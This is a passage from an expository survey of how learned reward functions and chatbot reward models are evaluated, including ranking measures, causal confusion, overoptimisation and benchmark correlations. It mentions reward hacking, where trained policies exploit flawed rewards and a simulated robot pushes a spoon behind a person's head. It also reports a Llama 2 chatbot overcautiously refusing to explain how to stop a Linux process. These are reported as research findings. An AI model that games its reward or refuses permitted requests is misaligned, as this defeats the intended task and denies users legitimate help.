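| Learned by AIRL | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.88 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | −30.4 |

The function learned from comparisons is good, since a policy trained on it does almost as well as one trained on the true reward (−5.2). But its correlation drops to 0.74 on expert trajectories, probably because these are so close in quality that small errors can reorder them. The AIRL function's correlation of 0.88 on the mixture overstates its quality. The mixture contains very good and very bad trajectories, which are easy to tell apart, and the policy trained on this function fails.

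Gleave and colleagues built Mirage to defeat such tests. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random movement rarely gets that far and an expert has no reason to go there, so Mirage looks nearly correct on both kinds of trajectory. Trajectories from the mixture get around the wall and then stray near that spot, so only they reveal the flaw. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.017 on random movements and 0.397 on the mixture.

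For the learned functions, EPIC was much steadier. Its distances varied less than twofold across the three sets, and the order of the functions never changed. With ERC, the AIRL function was 22 times as far from the true reward as the function learned from comparisons when tested on random movements, but only 1.5 times as far when tested on expert ones. With the third measure, which searches for the nearest equivalent reward function, the same ratio fell from 96 to 2. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

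Plausibility matters because a reward function can be wrong about impossible steps and still train a good policy. Wulfe and colleagues showed this in a simulation where an agent steers between bouncing balls. They wrote a reward function that matches the true one, apart from shaping, on every possible step and returns random noise on impossible steps. A policy trained on this function did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. The function's DARD distance from the true reward was 0, but its EPIC distance was 0.642 because EPIC also uses rewards for impossible steps. A function learned from reward values had a DARD distance of 0.028 and an EPIC distance of 0.690, and it also produced a good policy. Ranking recorded trajectories avoids penalizing a function for its rewards on impossible steps, but ranking imagined or artificially altered trajectories may not.

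### Causal confusion

Testing on many trajectories doesn't help if the same features always occur together in them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up the larger of two boxes. In every training comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward function that depends only on colour fits this data perfectly and scores 100% on any number of new pairs with the same colours, but it scores 0% on pairs with the colours swapped.

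Tien and colleagues studied this failure, which they call causal confusion, in three simulated tasks. They generated 324 trajectories per task with the spoiled expert policies described above, formed all 52,326 pairs, and labelled them with the true reward. A neural network learned a reward function from these labels. The test used 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

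| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor policy training does not explain the gap. In the feeding task, the learned reward function assigned a return of 277 to the policy trained on it and only 124 to the much better policy, so the optimiser had found behaviour that the function scored highly.

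In the feeding task, the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position between the spoon and the mouth, rather than a smaller distance. The spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings, so the two quantities decreased together. The signed difference keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, fast rotation correlated slightly with high reward, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

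More data did not help in every task. When the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding went from 6% to 60%, but success at scratching only went from 0% to 1%. On a simulated running robot, the function learned from the larger data sets no longer clearly preferred the worse policy. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network could observe directly.

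A better measure on the same trajectories would not have solved the problem either. Tien and colleagues calculated the EPIC distance from the true reward for two reward functions learned for the feeding task, one trained on partly mistaken labels and one on correct labels. The function trained on partly mistaken labels was closer to the true reward on the trajectories used for reward learning (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the trajectories that policies produced during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130).

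Breaking up the coincidence works better. Hwang and colleagues tested their reward models separately on pairs with the original colours and pairs with swapped colours. Their method, which also learns from people's stated reasons, was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives under such shifts. Swapping requires a guess about which features might mislead the model. A researcher without such a guess can train a policy on the learned reward and add its trajectories to the test set. The result for these trajectories needs to be reported separately, because one wrongly ordered pair among 1,771 lowers the overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, even if that pair matters most.

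### Relearning failure

A reward function can also work for one policy and fail for the next, as the AIRL function in the maze did. In many methods, a policy and a reward function develop together. The policy produces movements, people compare them, the algorithm updates the reward function, and the policy trains further. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this policy the sampler. They then freeze the finished reward function and use it to train a new policy, the relearner, from scratch.

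In their main experiment, a simulated running robot learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, labelled by the true reward with some random error. Only the sampler's total training varied, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each budget, the researchers ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each learned reward. Samplers with more training earned more true reward, but their relearners earned less.

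The likely reason is that a sampler with a large budget soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running and few show the transition from bad to good. The reward function therefore learns little about the movements every new policy starts with. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the effect did not appear when they repeated the comparison in a small grid world.

Another grid world shows the mechanism more clearly. It has two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The sampler seldom left that room, so the data hardly constrained the reward for the outer room, and a single neural network sometimes wrongly assigned very high values there. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many got a return near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, these errors shrank and every relearner did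 at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so watching them would not have revealed the difference.

If anyone will use the reward function to train new policies, the ranking test therefore needs trajectories from untrained and half-trained policies as well as the sampler's late ones. If nobody will use the reward function again once the sampler is trained, the failure may not matter.

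### How many trajectories are enough?

The 1,770 test pairs that Tien and colleagues used come from only 60 trajectories, so they are no more independent than pairs made from ratings. Treating them as independent gives an accuracy of 96.6% a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. A better approximation for $n$ trajectories is

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across trajectories, of the chance that the reward function orders a trajectory correctly against a randomly chosen other one. If $\sigma$ is 5 percentage points, the standard error is about 1.3 points, three times the naive figure.

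A bootstrap also gives a confidence interval, without a formula. The researcher draws 60 trajectories at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and calculates the accuracy on all pairs of different trajectories in the draw. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the accuracies form the interval.

If the trajectories come in groups, the researcher should draw whole groups. Jain and colleagues' 2,100 household trajectories come from 35 tasks, and their 1,300 grocery trajectories come from 16. Trajectories from the same task share objects and surroundings, so for a claim about new tasks, the sample size is closer to the number of tasks than the number of trajectories. Resampling tasks does not account for the uncertainty from relying on one expert.

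The number of trajectories needed also varies by domain. In one, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* found that TAC scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. This is encouraging for experts with little time, but a small set can easily leave out a rare kind of movement.

*Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) offers two further checks on whether a result depends on the particular tasks in a test. The paper ranks AI agents rather than reward functions, but the checks would work just as well for comparing reward functions. It takes the return as given and compares how soon each agent reaches each level of it. In one of its measures, an agent that reaches every level up to 0.75 of the full return before its rival, and every higher level after its rival, scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

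In the split-half test, Diaz randomly divides the tasks into two halves, ranks the agents on each half, and calculates Kendall's tau between the two rankings. He repeats this 100 times and averages the results. The measure just described reached 0.85, against 0.73 for the plain success rate, which left 75% of individual comparisons tied. The leave-one-out test removes one task at a time and records the share of agent pairs whose order a single removal can reverse. That share was 1.9% for the new measure and 5.5% for a measure that divides success by the number of steps.

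Removing one task never reversed the order of two agents under the success rate, because it can at worst turn a lead into a tie. Yet on simulated agents whose true order was known, the success rate put only 12.8% of pairs in the right order. Stability under resampling therefore does not rule out a systematic error. For example, a reward function that depends only on colour would get the same perfect score on both halves of a test set in which the large box is always red.

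## Whether a better ranking gives better behaviour

Even on a representative test set, a better ranking does not guarantee better behaviour, because a ranking measure averages over many trajectories while an agent looks for the one with the highest return.

Suppose an expert rates 100 trajectories, 20 at each grade from 1 to 5. A reward function orders 99 of them correctly but gives the highest return to a trajectory rated 1. It misorders 80 of the 4,000 pairs with different ratings, so the pairwise error is 2% and Kendall's tau, leaving out ties, is 0.96. But a policy that maximises this reward function carries out one of the worst movements in the set. The failure shows in nDCG@1, which is 0.20, the lowest possible value here, and nDCG@3 is 0.62.

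A second reward function puts a trajectory rated 5 first and orders the other 99 at random. Its tau is about 0.02 and its nDCG@1 is 1. A robot that has to choose one of these 100 trajectories would do much better with the second function.

The harm done by the first function depends on how widely the robot searches. Suppose the robot sees only $n$ of the 100 trajectories, drawn at random, and carries out the one with the highest return:

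| Trajectories to choose from | Chance of choosing the bad one | Average expert rating of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 4.5 |
| 20 | 20% | 4.2 |
| 50 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100% | 1.0 |

Choosing from more trajectories helps at first, because the reward function ranks nearly all of them correctly. Beyond about eight, the growing chance of including the one bad trajectory it ranks too high outweighs the benefit, and choosing from 50 is no better than choosing at random. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Chatbot developers use the same kind of selection, called best-of-n sampling, when they generate several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest.

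### When the robot only chooses

The robot arms of Jain and colleagues carry out the planned movement they rank first, so their behaviour is as good as the movement at the top of the ranking. There is no policy training step in between that could go wrong.

Theory supports this defence. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. But the first function above is 98% accurate, so this result does not cover it.

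The defence also holds only as long as the robot chooses from lists of paths like those in the test. A planner that proposes a thousand paths instead of sixty is more likely to find one that the reward function overrates. If an engineer replaced the planner with an algorithm that adjusts each path to raise its learned score, the robot would soon be choosing among movements unlike any that the expert rated.

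### Low error without low regret

Training a policy is a much wider search than choosing from a list. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) cites a theoretical paper by Fluri and colleagues (2024) subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". The example of the hundred trajectories gives one reason. If the same bad trajectory comes first among a million instead of a hundred, the pairwise error falls to 0.0002%, but a policy that fully maximises the reward does just as badly. A low error rate is therefore not enough by itself to guarantee low regret, unless it is zero.

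This case makes the coverage factor $K$ in EPIC's regret limit large. If the steps of the bad trajectory make up a millionth of the data, $K$ is about a million and the limit is too loose to be useful.

Razin and colleagues identify a separate problem, which arises even when the ranking is perfect. Chatbot developers usually train with policy gradient methods. The language model, which is the policy here, produces answers, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the likely answers all have nearly the same reward, the algorithm has little to work with. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference in reward between two answers $y$ and $y'$ drawn from the policy $\pi$:

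$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right]$$

The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still produce a tiny variance, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between rewards.

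Some perfectly accurate reward models therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly. Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model that orders almost every pair wrongly can train a policy quickly, provided it gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others. The training time is inversely proportional to how often the untrained policy already produces that answer. Both results assume exact rather than estimated gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer. The second function in the opening example has a similar weakness in its ranking, and could work well for training if it rated its first choice far above the rest.

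To test the theory, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. They also built a reward model that kept the true order but shrank the gaps between rewards. They first put all rewards on a common scale, because multiplying rewards by ten multiplies their variance by a hundred.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on answers from a public data set |
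|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the public data set | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the model that had the true order and smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated with the variance at 0.83 but with accuracy on the policy's own answers at −0.28. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because it comes from six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, and they say the relationship depends on which models are included.

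Accuracy matters more as training continues, because with an imperfect reward model the true reward levels off sooner and may start to fall. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on the public answers but low accuracy on the policy's own answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. This is another reason to include the policy's own output in a ranking test.

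### Errors that help

Some ranking errors even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse how policy gradient training moves probability between answers. In their simplest case, each answer $y$ has an adjustable score $z_y$, and a higher score makes the answer more likely. The score changes at the rate

$$\frac{d z_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\left(r(y) - V\right)$$

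where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $V$ is the policy's average reward. A common answer with a fairly good reward can therefore gain faster than a rare answer with an excellent one.

An error that would lower a reward function's result on a ranking test can help the policy reach the best answer sooner. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The mediocre answer's score rises at a rate of 0.284 and the best answer's at 0.016, so the policy shifts towards the mediocre answer and can then produce little else for a very long time. If the reward function wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the best answer's score rises, and the policy reaches that answer sooner.

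Other errors make almost no difference. An answer that the policy hardly ever produces has little influence on training within a limited time, and training generally doesn't make an answer with a below-average reward more likely, whatever its exact rank. Mistakes at the bottom of a ranking therefore hardly affect a skilled policy, though they can misdirect the training of an untrained one.

Shang and colleagues used this idea to adjust pairwise accuracy. Their version does not count a wrongly ordered pair as an error if the rejected answer's reward is below the average for the policy's own answers. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and compared the gains in a simulated true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gains better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

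In another experiment, the researchers tested partial credit by asking a language model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start of training, giving half the reward for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one. Giving a reward only for satisfying both could teach the model both. When the constraints were about equally easy, either reward tended to work well.

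### Reward trees for flying

Bewley and colleagues, whose reward trees came up earlier, measured both ranking and behaviour. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) describes the same experiments in more detail. The aim is to capture fast-jet pilots' judgement in rules that people can read.

In each task, an agent flies a simulated jet relative to a second aircraft. In Follow, the other jet flies straight, and the agent has to turn onto its path and stay with it. In Chase, the other jet flies erratically, and the agent has to keep it in sight at a set distance without dropping too low. In Land, the agent approaches a runway, and the second aircraft marks the ideal landing position.

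Real pilots' time is expensive, so a formula judged the flights. For Chase, it was

$$R = -\left(|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{sight error} + 5 \times |\text{roll}| + 100 \times [\text{altitude} < 50]\right)$$

where the last bracket is 1 if the jet is below an altitude of 50 and 0 otherwise. The formula for Follow is a plain weighted sum of three quantities. The one for Land has more than a dozen terms, including penalties for high g-force and for touching the ground before the runway.

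The agent flew 200 times per run. After each flight, the formula compared the new trajectory with randomly chosen earlier ones, for a total of 1,000 comparisons per run. The algorithm then updated the reward function, which the agent used to plan its next flight. The researchers did ten runs each with a neural network, a tree that chose its rules to reduce the number of wrongly ordered pairs, and a tree that used an older criterion based on variance.

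They measured behaviour by the oracle regret ratio, the oracle being the judging formula:

$$\mathrm{ORR} = \frac{G_{\text{oracle}} - G_{\text{learned}}}{G_{\text{oracle}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

The three values of $G$ are the true returns of an agent that plans with the formula itself, an agent that plans with the learned reward, and a random policy. A ratio of 0 means that nothing was lost, and 1 means that the agent was no better than random. These are the medians:

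| Task | Neural network | Tree that reduces wrong pairs | Tree that reduces variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | .000 | .120 | .284 |
| Chase | −.030 | .040 | .126 |
| Land | .014 | .050 | .062 |

The first kind of tree made fewer ranking errors than the network on two tasks, Follow and Land. Bewley and colleagues conclude that reproducing a set of preferences and learning a good policy are different problems.

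Overfitting may explain the trees' lower error on those comparisons, so the results on separate trajectories are more informative. The researchers calculated Kendall's tau between learned and true returns on flights by agents that planned with the true formula but took some random actions. The network matched or slightly beat the better tree on these flights, and the tree that reduces wrong pairs generally beat the other tree. These results roughly agree with the regret ratios. The experiment gives good reason to test on separate trajectories, but only modest evidence that a better ranking can produce worse behaviour.

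The structure of a tree may explain part of its loss. A tree gives every state in the same branch the same reward, so the agent gains nothing by improving within a branch. In one tree for Chase, the smallest distance in any rule was 43.3, although the formula favoured a distance of 20. Even so, that tree's agent did slightly better than one planning with the true formula. The negative ratios in these experiments may mean that a learned reward sometimes guides the planner better than the true one. Razin and colleagues saw something similar early in the training of their language models.

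Bewley and colleagues write that with real people, their quantitative measures would "mostly be undefined", because nobody knows the true reward. They could still compute the share of wrongly predicted comparisons, but not the regret ratio. They therefore also plotted and inspected 500 flights for the best run of each method.

The network's agents flew almost indistinguishably from agents with the true formula. In Follow, the better tree's agents flew nearly the same way as the network's, despite the difference in regret. In Chase, the better tree's agents dropped below the safe altitude in only eight of the 500 flights. The other tree's agents sometimes failed to reach the target position in Follow, and they descended later and less smoothly in Land. Inspecting flights can reveal faults that are not visible in an average. However, choosing the best of ten runs makes every method look better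 than it is, and choosing that run by regret requires the true reward.

### Objective mismatch

Many more researchers encountered the same question through chatbots. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the problem objective mismatch. The term comes from research on robots that learn to predict the effects of their actions, where the most accurate predictor is not always the best one for control. In chatbot training, developers aim for a reward model that agrees with held-out comparisons, train the policy to raise the reward, and then evaluate the chatbot with other tests. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next.

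Reward models at the time typically reached at most 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons. One symptom of the mismatch was a Llama 2 chatbot that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Lambert and Calandra presented an argument, not an experiment, and called for measurements of how closely the stages are related.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the improvement in the resulting policy. They made ten reward models by reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as attempts to learn it, which gave 90 combinations. They used the rewards for best-of-n sampling or for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method. The correlation between accuracy and the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved was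 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Policies trained on equally accurate models could still differ considerably.

They also compared ranking measures on sets of five answers per prompt. These are the Spearman correlations with the policy's result:

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| nDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |

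The differences are about as large as the reported uncertainty, so the choice between nDCG and tau hardly mattered. It might matter more when errors are concentrated at the top of the ranking, because the two measures disagree most in that case. The reward models here differed because of randomly reversed labels, which probably damage the whole ranking fairly evenly.

How well accuracy predicted results depended on the quality of the answers being compared. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-n sampling when the test paired middling answers with poor ones, and for PPO, which optimised harder, when the test paired top answers with middling ones.

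Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would mean if a learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Let $d$ be the share of a gain in learned reward that is real, which equals the true reward's variance divided by the learned reward's variance. Their formula for accuracy contains an integral, but it simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

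At 60% accuracy, about a tenth of any gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward. At 75% it is half, and at 90% it is about nine-tenths. With this kind of random noise, harder optimisation always increases true reward on average, though by less than the learned reward suggests. In one experiment the true reward hardly fell as optimisation increased, but in another it fell for almost every learned model, including models of similar accuracy. Random noise can't explain that fall, which requires errors that are worse where the learned reward is high, like the bad trajectory at the top of the hundred.

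### Benchmarks checked against trained chatbots

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested with real people whether a better ranking gives better behaviour. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human comparisons and a set of answers that a program can check for correctness. They used each of nine well-known reward models to select preferred and rejected answers from 16 candidates per prompt. They then trained a copy of the same chatbot on each set of choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Users of a public website cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting chatbots.

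Pairwise accuracy on the human comparisons predicted the votes best, and the benchmark as a whole reached a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Kendall's and Spearman's correlations hardly predicted the votes, but this study used them to compare rankings of 20 chatbots, so the result isn't evidence against using Kendall's tau for single trajectories or answers.

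With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures and subjects before they singled out the best predictors, which tends to make the best one look better than it is. The result against RewardBench is also limited, because they had selected models that scored well on it. Those models' scores varied little, which tends to weaken any correlation. A reward model's weakest subjects predicted the votes better than its average did, a finding that deserves a further test. Training may exploit any weakness in the reward model, which would explain the result.

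Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used many more reward models in *RewardBench 2*. In most subjects of their benchmark, a model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when the reward model chose the best of 16 answers.

The results after PPO were quite different. Malik and colleagues trained chatbots with 17 reward models and tested them on nine tasks. The benchmark identified the poor reward models, but all the decent ones, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, produced about equally good chatbots. Some of the highest-scoring models did worse. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, and performance dropped sharply when that language model came from a different line of development than the chatbot. Performance also dropped when the reward model had learned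 from a different kind of prompt. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy a top model's recipe rather than use the model itself.

Benchmarks from 2026 have found weaker links. *Personalized RewardBench* compares its ranking of reward models with their results in use. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out reasons for their verdicts. The table sets their correlations beside the earlier ones:

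| Source | Use of the reward | Correlation between test and result |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 0.77 |
| Shang and colleagues | Policy gradient | Below 0.4 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Best-of-n | 0.26 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | PPO | 0.37 |
| *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |

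The values from Shang and colleagues and *Personalized RewardBench* are Spearman correlations, and the others are Pearson correlations.

Differences in the range of reward models probably explain part of the spread. Malik and colleagues included very weak and very strong models, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. On one data set in *R-Align*, all the reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, so chance could easily change their order. A stricter score that also took the models' reasons into account correlated with the results at 0.947 on that data set. The Spearman values in *Personalized RewardBench* suggest that it compared only six reward models, in which case a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance. It also reports an nDCG of 0.93 for the same comparison with PPO results, another example of nDCG looking impressive when no baseline is given.

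The way the reward is used probably explains another part. Malik and colleagues and Wen and colleagues each tested best-of-n sampling and PPO, and in both studies accuracy predicted results better for best-of-n sampling than for PPO. Fudan NLP Lab's *RMB*, another benchmark, reports that test sets in a best-of-n format predict later results better than test sets of pairs do.

### How hard the reward is optimised

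Researchers often express the strength of optimisation as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy's choices have moved from those of the policy it started from. For best-of-n sampling, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.6 for a choice from 4 answers, 1.8 for 16 and 3.2 for 64. Each doubling of $n$ adds less than 0.7, so choosing from even a large list optimises only moderately. Frick and colleagues estimate that choosing from 32 answers produces about as much divergence as typical PPO training. PPO can go further, so developers often add a penalty to limit the divergence. Wen and colleagues left the penalty out, which may be one reason accuracy predicted their PPO results less well.

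A test can vary the strength of optimisation directly. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best of the first k answers for each k from 1 to 32, and plotted how often the pick was correct. On a set of programming problems, many reward models picked correct answers less often as k grew.

A robotics researcher could draw the same curve from an expert's existing Likert scores by letting the reward function choose from random subsets of the rated trajectories, as in the table at the start of this section. The curve begins at the average rating and ends at the rating that nDCG@1 uses. If it turns down before the end, the reward function is already unreliable for a robot that chooses from a list of that length. If it rises all the way, the function is good enough for choosing from such a list, but reinforcement learning may still find movements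 outside the list.
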